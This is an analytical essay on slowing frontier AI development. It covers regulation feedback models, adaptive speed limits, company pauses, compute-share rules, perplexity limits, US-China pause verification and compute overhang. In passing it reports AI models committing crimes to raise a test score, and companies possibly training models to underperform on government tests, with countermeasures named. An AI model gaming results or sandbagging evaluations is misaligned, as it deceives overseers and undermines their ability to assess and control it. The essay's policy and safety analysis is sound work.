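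- Safety researchers also benefit from stronger AI, but they have to control more dangerous systems.
- AI harms people, public anger grows, and governments respond with regulation that limits capability.
- Activists speed up the conversion of harm into regulation, while companies with money at stake obstruct it.

Lobbying creates another feedback loop. As an economy comes to depend on AI, companies have more money and better arguments to oppose limits, so AI keeps growing. Voluntary commitments can have a similar effect by making binding rules seem unnecessary.

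Some of the pressure to regulate disappears at each step between an incident and the final rules. Many incidents never become public, and many that do are soon forgotten. In an invented example where 70% of the pressure survives each of five steps, only 17% reaches the final rules. Fixing one step completely would raise that to 24%. WillPetillo and colleagues therefore think that even mild transparency laws could matter a great deal if they make governments respond sooner. Amplifying the pressure would help even more, as could happen if the public overreacted to an incident or a politician acted before voters demanded it.

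A much smaller model tests when a limit can stop a process that feeds on itself. The post describes it in words. The equations below are a reconstruction:

C′ = a(C − L)

L′ = b(C − L)

C is capability, L is the strength of the limits on it, and C′ and L′ are how fast each one grows. The gap between them, C − L, is the capability that nobody is controlling. It drives further growth at rate a and new limits at rate b. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

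(C − L)′ = (a − b)(C − L)

so the gap shrinks if b is larger than a, and capability levels off. If the rates are equal, the gap stays the same and capability grows in a straight line. If b is smaller, capability grows exponentially.

Suppose capability starts at 1 with no limits, and a, its growth rate without regulation, is 10% a month. Without regulation, capability would double about every seven months, which happens to match METR's older trend.

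| Response rate, b | Capability after two years | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | Exponential growth |
| 5% a month | 5.6 | Exponential growth |
| 10% a month | 3.4 | Straight-line growth |
| 11% a month | 3.1 | Levels off at 11 |
| 20% a month | 1.9 | Levels off at 2 |

After two years, responses of 10% and 11% a month look much the same, but capability eventually stops growing only with the 11% response. Starting capability affects the level at which growth stops, but not whether it stops.

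Now suppose institutions respond at 6% a month, which is too slow to stop growth at 10%. If a slowdown halves the growth rate a to 5%, capability levels off at 6, but only if institutions keep responding at 6%. If their response also slows by half, capability follows the same path over twice the time, so the slowdown achieves only delay.

A slow response can be worse than a weak one. Suppose the limits react to the gap as it was some months ago. By a standard result for delayed feedback, growth can settle down only if the delay is shorter than one divided by the monthly growth rate, however strong the response. The delay must therefore be under ten months if growth is 10% a month, and under 20 months if it is 5%. With a longer delay, weak limits never catch up, while strong ones overshoot and make policy swing between too little control and too much. SB 53 took nearly 12 months, so a government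 that needed that long for every response would fail at 10% but could succeed at 5%. This is perhaps the best argument that a slowdown helps institutions even if they don't become more energetic.

However, nobody has measured b, and real governments don't respond smoothly. The full model represents incidents as a steady flow, but public anger often follows a few dramatic events. WillPetillo and colleagues did not test how much the results change when the assumptions do. They use the output mainly to check whether their reasoning is consistent, not as a forecast.

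### A limit that changes with the evidence

A regulator also has to decide how fast is too fast, usually while knowing less than the company it regulates. *Technology Speed Limits* studies this problem with a mathematical model in which a technology is either beneficial or harmful and a company decides how far to scale it up. Both the company and the regulator learn from larger systems and from the passage of time, but scaling up can't be undone.

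The regulator in the model doesn't know what the company has learned privately or exactly what the company wants. It knows only that the company is more willing than society to take risks, because the company captures a large share of the gains or bears too little of the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. At each point, the regulator caps the technology's scale at the level it would choose if it were in charge and had only its own information, and it revises the cap as evidence arrives. The company may go more slowly without penalty but may never exceed the cap.

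Suppose the next model would bring society a gain of 1 if it is safe and a loss of 3 if it isn't. Society should proceed only if the chance that it's safe is above 75%. The company gains or loses 1, so it would proceed at anything above 50%. If the regulator's evidence suggests a 60% chance, the cap stops the company. If new evidence raises that estimate to 80%, the regulator raises the cap. A company whose private tests suggest only 40% will then stop by itself, and society is better off than if the regulator had been running the project, because the regulator would have proceeded. If the private tests suggest 60%, the company will proceed when it shouldn't, but so would the regulator.

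The adaptive limit therefore guarantees that society does at least as well, on average, as it would if the regulator controlled the technology directly, whatever the company knows and however much it likes risk. No other rule can guarantee more, because in the worst case the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't. Of the rules that offer this guarantee, the adaptive limit is the only one the regulator never has a reason to abandon halfway through, so it doesn't depend on politicians keeping a promise.

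This result is useful, but it guarantees a badly informed regulator only the best outcome possible with poor information, which could still be terrible. The model also has one company and no foreign rival, and it leaves open who should set the limit and how to enforce it. When the model includes time for building institutions, it assumes that a harmful technology has some chance of becoming safe as time passes. That chance would be smaller if a government did nothing with a slowdown.

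Real laws also adapt slowly. California's SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that this threshold made sense when the legislature passed the bill in the summer of 2024 but was more or less obsolete by January 2025. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the threshold would have required a new bill. SB 53 is better because it requires a state department to recommend updates every year, but the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, currently doubles more than three times a year. A limit on the pace of AI development that followed the evidence would need an agency with the power to change it within weeks.

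### Could the time go to waste?

The Civitas Institute notes that Congress has held dozens, perhaps hundreds, of hearings on AI since ChatGPT appeared in 2022 without passing a law to vet models before companies release them. Critics can reasonably ask why another two years would go better. On this view, politicians act only in a crisis, and a slowdown would make the crisis feel further away.

The record partly supports them. California's lawsuit and the EU's inquiries followed the Hugging Face break-in, and Amodei thinks visible evidence of danger and a public backlash have made policymakers unusually open to action. But California and New York had both passed their laws before the break-in, so governments don't always need a crisis to act. They may need one to pass stronger rules, since neither state requires much more than disclosure.

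Slower growth wouldn't necessarily remove the warnings about AI's dangers. Companies would keep using and testing systems that already misbehave, and the public would see more incidents at each level of capability. If small incidents are what move governments, this should put more pressure on them to act at each level, even if it puts less on them in any given month. However, people could come to see such incidents as normal.

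Lobbyists can also use the extra time. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only in December, after industry opposition and negotiations that cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. SB 1047 failed. But the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. So lobbying has weakened and delayed AI laws, but in these cases it has not permanently prevented them. It is less clear whether companies' voluntary promises will now replace binding rules. In October 2026, Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory framework from President Trump while official investigations of them were growing.

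### Building the option to act

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, argue that governments can prepare without slowing anything. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost whatever it takes on being able to regulate well later. The money would go on:

- confidential reports from AI companies and, later, audits
- protection for employees who warn the government about serious risks
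- testing of new models and better security for model weights
- expert staff, whom both the US and the EU struggle to hire
- rules that an agency can update without new legislation.

Most of this would place very little burden on companies. One reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. It lapsed after Trump revoked the executive order behind it. The IFP report on pacing similarly proposes 23 preparatory measures that should be worth having even if automated AI research turns out to be less dangerous than people fear. They include better defences in society and ways to check whether other countries keep an agreement. IFP also worries that an unprepared government would respond to a crisis with a crude measure such as a broad ban on data centres.

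More government capacity can also do harm. An agency with new powers may look for reasons to use them, and a government could turn them against its opponents. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list because of this risk. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use emergency powers to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation.

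The American Enterprise Institute's *The Value of Waiting* uses option value to argue against hasty rules. A regulator that waits can act later with better information, while a bad rule may be hard to remove. This is right about ordinary products, but the same reasoning supports slowing AI if building it is harder to undo than regulating it, as *Technology Speed Limits* assumes. That would be the case if building AI led to an irreversible loss of control, since legislators can repeal a law, even if slowly.

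The dated cases show that preparation is slow too, which is a more practical problem with relying on it alone. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Germany committed itself to supporting the development of AI safety institutes, but it did not formally decide to set up its own until 8 June 2026, according to LawAI, Winter and Bullock's institute. Winter and Bullock say that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, and conclude that governments must start before the dangers are obvious. If AI research speeds up as much as METR's evidence suggests it might, starting now may still be too late without a slowdown.

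In the small model of growth and limits, preparation has the same effect as a slowdown. With growth at 10% a month and a response of 6%, doubling the response to 12% makes capability level off at 6, just as halving growth did. Doubling the response of a small, badly funded agency is probably much easier than halving the growth of a global industry. That is a good reason to build capacity first, especially since governments without enough staff would lose the first months of a slowdown to hiring. But a government that can't hire fast enough would need both more capacity and a slowdown.

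## Can a slowdown be enforced?

To enforce a slowdown, someone must be able to see how fast a developer is moving and stop it before cheating brings a lasting advantage. How hard this is depends on whom the limit binds. A company can hold itself back whenever its leaders choose. To hold companies back, a government needs a law and inspectors. Two rival governments need a way to check on each other, and most people who call a slowdown unenforceable are thinking of limits between rivals.

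### What companies do voluntarily

Amodei's September plan starts with inspection. Each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and assess both how it trains models and the finished models. Amodei cites banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The later steps, an agreement between companies in democratic countries and then one between governments, are harder. Amodei warns that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and needs government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. He also accepts that compliance by authoritarian governments would be difficult to verify.

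In his November sequel, Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and that a White House accord recommends similar steps for the whole industry. He also proposes five principles for a law on frontier AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, sets out these principles and Anthropic's voluntary steps.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic already does |
|---|---|---|
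| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Part of this, some of which state law already requires |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release or internal training | Nothing that matches the power to block |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access | Begun |
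| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help to improve the next one | A 14-day wait |
| Pacing | Thresholds that block stronger models unless safety and security have improved to match | A delay in training the next model and a pause in releasing new ones |

Anthropic's delay is real but short. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November until at least January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also stopped the general release of new advanced models. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", and *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that more than 100 staff are moving to safety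 work. The 14-day wait is much milder, since METR's time horizons grow by about 9% in two weeks at the current rate.

OpenAI has held back too. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, at "a real competitive cost".

One company can slow down, but outsiders can't yet hold it to a promise. Anthropic describes its measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and it decides when they end. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A limit that froze every company's position would benefit the leader, which is a good reason for someone else to set and enforce it.

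### Four rules a government could impose

The AI Futures Project has worked out four rules for American companies. It would introduce the easiest first, and would impose either minimum compute shares or a lag on research models, but not both.

The easiest slowdown to enforce is a temporary pause. Companies would have to use their compute to run existing models for outside customers and leave the rest idle. An inspector would only have to confirm that no chips were training models or running experiments. Companies could still generate training data for the restart, and human engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run. The project accepts this because neither activity lets a company train a frontier model, and it regards the pause as a stopgap until inspectors are ready to enforce subtler restrictions.

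Rules could require companies to use minimum shares of their compute for specified purposes, which would let capability research continue at a low level. A company might have to use at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. An inspector would have to check how much compute goes to each use and whether the customers are genuine. A company could get around these rules by letting a friendly outside firm generate training data with its models and then buying the data back, or by training new models on records of what customers did. The project would ban both. It suggests that whistleblowers might be enough to expose cheating if the penalties were harsh, but would prefer auditors with the access of a privileged employee.

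Those auditors would have to measure compute use precisely. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a company that secretly moved another 5% of its compute into capability research would advance 41% faster than the rule allows.

They would also have to distinguish safety research from capability research, although most projects contain some of each. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the code and results from their safety share. A company that used this share for capability research would pay for all of it but share the benefit with its competitors. However, companies may not want to use their newest code in published experiments, and safety research on older code is less useful. Auditors would therefore allow some secrecy. The required share would start at about 5% and rise only if it produced safety research without too much progress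 in capability. The project's own forecast still assumes that the full safety share would advance capability as much as another 5% of compute would.

The government would adjust the shares after testing the companies' unreleased models, which gives companies a reason to make those models do badly. The project replies that testers can train a model further on AI research tasks to bring out hidden ability, while AI auditors search the company's research for signs that it taught the model to fail.

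A lag on research models would restrict the AI that companies use for AI research, rather than the models they develop. Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could help with the research. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling at the rate METR measured, these models would handle tasks less than a fifth as long as the newest ones can. Inspectors would have to examine what a company's AI systems were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this.

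A company could disguise research as testing, safety work or monitoring, all of which the AI Futures Project would ideally exempt. The project would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. A reader who commented on the project's post pointed out that it is also hard to say when training ends. A company might keep improving an old model and claim that its nine months had already passed. Anthropic could evade its 14-day wait in the same ways, because it can still use the new model for safety and security work.

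The project's ideal rule is a cap on assessed risk, which the government would calculate as a weighted average of independent assessors' estimates. The assessors would need to see nearly everything, from the company's plans for its next training run to whether a particular employee has the authority to switch off a misbehaving model. Because they would be judging future risk, a company would have more reason to argue that the evidence is reassuring than to hide it. The project admits that building an institution that can resist this pressure is difficult. A government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove that the assessors were biased. Cheating and favouritism are much easier to expose when the rule is based on a share of compute.

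### Measuring capability

A limit on capability itself would be less intrusive, but it needs a measure that works for every company. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. After pretraining, a model gives a probability to each possible next word fragment, or token. Its loss is then

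loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token)

and perplexity is e^loss. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a private test made from OpenAI's own code, which corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7. The model was about as uncertain as somebody choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

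Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants companies to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* how Altman and Brockman then called for a series of limits, with safeguards required before each step up.

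A limit in that range would matter soon. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, compared with 0.022 a year before then. At the new rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to Pachocki's range in five or six months, instead of about three years at the old rate.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures on 4 December and offered to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argues that loss is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. It doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet score 127 and 142.5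 on Anthropic's index of capability. A company could obey a limit on loss by stopping pretraining just short of it and relying more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. The Hugging Face break-in, in which models committed crimes to get a better test score, suggests that rewarding models for results can lead them to pursue those results by harmful means.

The companies' figures aren't comparable either, because each tests its models on its own code. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. If one company splits the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, they will report losses of 0.92 and 0.71 per token. The second model would seem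 about to enter Pachocki's range, although it is no better than the first.

This part of the problem is fairly easy to solve. Outside evaluators could keep a secret text, test every company's models on it, and divide the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Reinforcement learning is harder to deal with, because measuring its effects requires testing the finished model, and a company can try to game those tests too. Pachocki proposed combining perplexity with other measurements, so that a company would at least have to cheat in several ways at once.

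### What this means for limits on compute

Many proposals limit the compute used in a training run, because operations are easy to count. Kaplan's reply weakens the case for these limits by arguing that better algorithms have contributed more than extra compute to recent gains in capability. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He also said people often overestimate how much compute the company needs. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it may not cover some of the most capable models.

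A fixed ceiling on training compute also becomes looser every year. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two thirds a year, a ceiling of 10^26 operations would allow as much capability two years from now as a ceiling of 9 × 10^26 allows today. To keep the ceiling equally strict, the government would have to cut it by two thirds each year. For this reason, a pseudonymous commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers perplexity to compute as a measure, but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right one.

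Limits on research compute hold up better. Researchers need chips to run the experiments that produce better algorithms, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. However, a limit set as a fixed percentage of a company's compute allows more research compute as the total grows. If the total doubles every six months, 5% of it after a year is as much as 20% was at the start. That is one reason the AI Futures Project would measure capability and keep adjusting the shares.

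### Access and legal power

Most of these rules work only if inspectors can see inside the companies. The best existing example is METR's access to Anthropic, which is voluntary. Readers commenting on the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that a company could cooperate while the findings had little effect on it, then narrow the access once an audit might stop a training run. Bank examiners don't have this problem because the law gives them access and they can arrive unannounced. Amodei's comparison with banking therefore describes the law he wants better than it describes Anthropic's current arrangement.

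The AI Futures Project says the US government could order companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. One of its readers disagrees because no existing statute mentions frontier training runs or capability limits. The government could try the Defense Production Act, but Congress wrote it to make factories produce more. It could also try the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but the Supreme Court has ruled that this law does not let a president impose peacetime tariffs, and the Court may be just as unwilling to let a president use it to ration compute. The reader expects a new statute and the rules under it to take four to six years. Another reader replies that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

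The legal objection is strong, but it concerns what Congress has authorised rather than what inspectors can do. Only a handful of American companies train frontier models, in very large data centres inside the country, and the government can fine them or shut them down. It is therefore too strong to call a slowdown within one country "unenforceable". A pause or a minimum share for customers looks enforceable soon after Congress passes a law, while a cap on assessed risk would need years of practice. The more serious doubt is how long one country would want to enforce a limit that its rivals ignored.

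### Inspecting another country

Governments can cheat in ways that companies can't, such as by tampering with monitoring equipment, interfering with the supply of chips or building a secret data centre. Software that certifies what a computer has run may be good enough for companies, but the AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement would need hardware as well. It suggests taps that monitor the traffic on a data centre's network, and modifications that let a data centre run AI models but not train them. Without such preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips during a pause, which would be fairly easy to check but extremely expensive.

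*AI 2040: Plan A*, the project's proposal for an international agreement, shows what a full system might look like. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its compute, and inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres. Training happens only in audited data centres, and AI research becomes public.

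The obvious weakness is undeclared chips, which the project calls dark compute. The project wants governments to stop them from accumulating before any agreement begins. Declared chips are dangerous too, because unused compute builds up during the pause and could allow very fast progress if the agreement collapsed. Plan A therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which threatens both sides with the loss of their chips.

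The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants a halt with no fixed end. Its strategy, called Off Switch and Halt, is to build the means to stop dangerous AI development and then use them. The institute's Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous research until development could continue safely. People could keep using today's safe applications. If better algorithms matter as much as Kaplan says, restricting research makes sense, since a limit on training alone would gradually become less effective. But inspectors can find a large data centre much more easily than a small group of researchers working on algorithms.

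The two governments were nowhere near this by early December 2026. After a summit in September, they had an AI dialogue and a hotline for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said, in an account quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), that the countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

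None of this limits the pace of development or lets anyone inspect a data centre. China's public statements leave room for an agreement about control, although Beijing attacked Amodei's plan because it would keep chip restrictions on China. IFP recommends using the dialogue to draw up joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify an agreement. These modest steps would save time if both governments later wanted a pause.

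### Why growing compute weakens a pause

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long two rivals would have good reason to keep a pause. In his main example, the leading country is six months ahead but could halt alone for 12 months before the follower caught up. The follower catches up more slowly as it gets closer because it has less left to copy.

Suppose both countries stop capability research and continue safety research. If the follower secretly restarts, the leader has to discover this and respond in less time than the follower needs to overtake it.

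This time shrinks even when nobody cheats. Both countries keep installing chips, so in Gan's model their research capacity doubles every 12 months. The follower still has the same distance to cover, but the later it starts, the faster it goes. For a follower that starts six months behind and relies entirely on its own research, Gan's formula becomes

catch-up time in months = 12 × log₂(1 + 0.414 / 2^(d/12))

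where d is the number of months since the pause began. The catch-up time is 6 months at the start, 3.3 months after a year and 1.7 months after two. A follower that mostly copies is slower at first and benefits less from new chips, so its time falls from 12 months to 8.6 and then 5.7.

Whether it would cheat depends on what each outcome is worth. Gan's example uses invented values, the same for both countries:

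- 2.5 if both keep the pause
- 1.0 if both race
- 3.2 for a country that cheats without facing a response in time
- 0.6 for a country that keeps waiting while the other cheats.

Without monitoring, each country does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer the pause. Monitoring changes this if a country that discovers cheating in time restarts its own programme, because the cheater then gets only the 1.0 of a race. If the chance of timely discovery is q, cheating is worth

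3.2 − 2.2q

which is no better than the honest 2.5 when q is at least 32%.

As the catch-up time falls, monitoring has to uncover cheating faster to keep that chance at 32%. In Gan's example, monitoring that would uncover cheating an average of m times a month costs each country 27 × m. Neither country will pay more than 1.5, because keeping the pause is worth only 1.5 more to it than racing.

| Months since the pause began | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Discovery rate needed, per month | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
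|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The value of a pause with enough monitoring to deter cheating falls below the 1.0 of a race at month 18.9, when the catch-up time drops under 6.9 months. From then on, the burden of that monitoring would outweigh the benefit of the pause, although the gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

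Gan's threshold, a 32% chance of discovery, is also low and would do little to reassure a government that feared a reckless rival. It deters a country that weighs the odds as Gan supposes, but a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring and cost 5.2, far more than the 1.5 either country would pay.

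### How long could a pause last?

A longer pause is much safer in Gan's simulations if both countries keep to it. The chance of catastrophe falls from 80% in a race to 27% with a 12-month pause, 7% with 24 months and 2.3% with 36. These figures assume that the first country to reach the end of the takeoff period removes the danger from the other's AI. If the second country's AI remains dangerous until that country also reaches the end, the chance of catastrophe with a 24-month pause is 79% rather than 7%.

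But in a 36-month pause, the incentives to comply fail from month 18.9 until about month 32, when a cheater no longer has time to catch up before the scheduled restart. A 24-month pause might avoid this. By Gan's catch-up times, a follower that started cheating after about month 16 would still be behind when the leader restarted on schedule, so the end date would start to protect the pause before the incentives fail. The follower could still narrow the gap, though, and Gan's game doesn't put a value on that.

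Regular review dates would help with a longer pause. Requiring inspectors to discover cheating within a year is strict enough in the first month, but after 12 months the follower needs only 8.6 months to catch up. At each review, the countries could require faster detection, pay for more monitoring or bring the restart forward. They would also have to prepare their response. If a country needs two months to restart its programme, the last review at which the pause is worth keeping comes at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

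Both countries could also extend the pause by committing to the same safety research and verifying that they do it. This makes keeping the pause safer but leaves racing and cheating as dangerous as before. In Gan's example, it raises the value of mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6, and the pause remains worth keeping until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to month 31.8, but if that cost doubles, the countries never agree to pause.

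These dates depend on invented values. If the follower has as much compute as the leader and is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months at the start, and no pause is possible at Gan's usual monitoring cost. When Gan replaces the invented risks with those from his own takeoff model, a race is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the pause is worthwhile only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the countries gain so little from cooperating that the pause stops being worthwhile almost immediately.

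A secret programme might also be small. In Gan's main example, the follower gets 81% of its early progress from copying, and its own research is only as productive as if it had 1.7% of the leader's compute. If that is roughly right, inspectors could find 98% of a country's chips and still miss enough to run such a programme. Better protection of models and research would slow the copying. Plan A's public research would make inspection easier but could give a cheater more to copy.

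It is fair to call a worldwide slowdown unenforceable at the end of 2026, because there are no inspectors, no agreed limits and no tested equipment. There is less reason to predict that a pause of one or two years between the United States and China would be unenforceable. Rival countries have verified compliance with limits on nuclear weapons, and far fewer countries could build frontier AI than signed the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. A five-year pause like Plan A's would be much harder to keep, and an indefinite halt harder still. The catch-up time shrinks only because compute keeps growing, so a long agreement would probably have to stop both countries from installing new AI chips. Inspectors would then have to watch chip factories as well as data centres.

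## Could a slowdown make catastrophe more likely?

Growing compute makes a pause harder to maintain and its end more dangerous. If companies stop capability research for two years while their compute keeps doubling every six months, they will have 16 times as much when they resume. This build-up, called a compute overhang, is probably the best-known way a slowdown could backfire. Critics also fear that a careful developer would lose its lead to a careless one, that safety researchers would run out of useful models to study, and that a temporary limit would never end. Some suspect that the companies asking for limits mainly want to hold back their competitors.

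### When a pause ends with a jump

In Gan's takeoff model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a company with 16 times the compute resumes research after a two-year pause at four times the speed. By the same equations, it then gets through the takeoff period in about six and a half months instead of 18. The pause therefore delays the most capable AI by only 12.5 months, and the most dangerous stretch passes much faster.

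The quick crossing is an advantage if, as Gan assumes, speed doesn't change the total step hazard. Suppose instead that doubling the speed doubles the total step hazard. Near the end of the takeoff period, where most of the danger lies, the company would be moving about twice as fast as without the pause. The step hazard would double and the state hazard would halve, raising their total by about a quarter if the two were initially equal. Safety research would offset this increase if each month of it removed about 2% of the later danger. Gan assumes 8.3%, so on these numbers the pause is still well worth having.

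The jump happens only if compute keeps growing during the pause and companies can use all of it as soon as the pause ends. Growth may slow anyway. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains that bigger projects take longer to build, and that investors who are unsure of their returns won't pay for everything at once. If compute doubled once a year instead of twice, it would quadruple during a two-year pause, and research would restart at only twice its earlier speed.

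A government could also restart research gradually. If a company's compute doubles every six months during a two-year pause, 3.1% of it at the end will equal the 50% that the company used for capability research before the pause. A limit that began at 3.1% and rose slowly would prevent the jump, as long as the pause ended on schedule. The AI researcher Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in 2023, doubted that it would end on schedule. She expected countries outside the pause to catch up, and thought the pressure to respond would force a government to end it hastily. She also worried about a 16-fold gain, but over ten years rather than two, because she counted only improvements in chips and not their growing number.

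### The overhang in AI 2040

The agreement in *AI 2040: Plan A* would deliberately create an enormous overhang by pausing software progress while compute kept growing. Compute would keep growing so that people could use large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones whose reasoning they can't follow. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates that total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* credits the "dry tinder" objection to Tom Davidson.

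The AI Futures Project thinks ten times the compute would make a software-driven takeoff about five times as fast. Gan's square root gives a factor of about 3.2. The table shows how long a takeoff that would originally have lasted a year would take if the agreement collapsed.

| Year of collapse | Growth in compute | Length of takeoff, AI Futures Project's estimate | Length of takeoff, Gan's square root |
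|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100-fold | 15 days | 5 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | 14 hours | 4 days |

Even the slower figures leave almost no time to respond. Companies would also have published algorithms that the agreement banned them from using, so a cheater could adopt all of them at once.

To make Plan A's threat of mutual compute destruction work, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and American chips would stop working unless China kept sending encrypted permission. China would put its data centres in Canada on the same terms.

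Forethought doubts that this would work. If inspectors took several days to notice cheating, the cheater might already have copied its models to safety or prepared to defend its data centres. A government might also decide not to carry out the threat, since the fear of retaliation that deters nuclear strikes would also deter a strike on the cheater. The country that enforced the agreement would lose its own data centres too, and both sides would have to destroy the factories and robots that could replace them. By then, these could make up most of the economy.

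Among other options, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but it is in tension with the goal of keeping people in control of AI.

The alternative is to freeze compute and let software improve slowly. This creates a much smaller overhang, but software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and the models that researchers can understand would be less capable. Forethought leans towards starting this way because governments could add compute later, whereas nobody would want to destroy existing data centres. That seems right, particularly while the threat of destruction remains untested.

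How much the overhang matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the agreement. If a takeoff is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster can't add much risk. But if a shortage of compute would have kept the takeoff slow and the risk at 10%, an agreement that fails could make things far worse. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo himself puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even under Plan A.

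### Why companies race towards a danger they share

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) shows why AI companies might go too fast even though a catastrophe caused by one would ruin them all. In the paper's model, three identical companies each choose how much compute to put into capability research. They want to survive and to reach advanced AI soon, and they compete for a commercial prize that a company is more likely to win if it gets there early. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival to the prize by 2.5.

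Let V be the amount by which the cumulative hazard would fall if all three companies took one month longer. A company that waits alone gets only a third of that benefit. It also loses 0.25% of its expected payoff because its rewards come later, and another 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize. It therefore waits only if

V/3 > 0.25% + 2.5%

which means V must be above 8.25%. If a common rule delays all three companies by a month, nobody's chance of winning changes. The companies as a group are then better off whenever V is above 0.25%, a bar 33 times lower.

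| Situation | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
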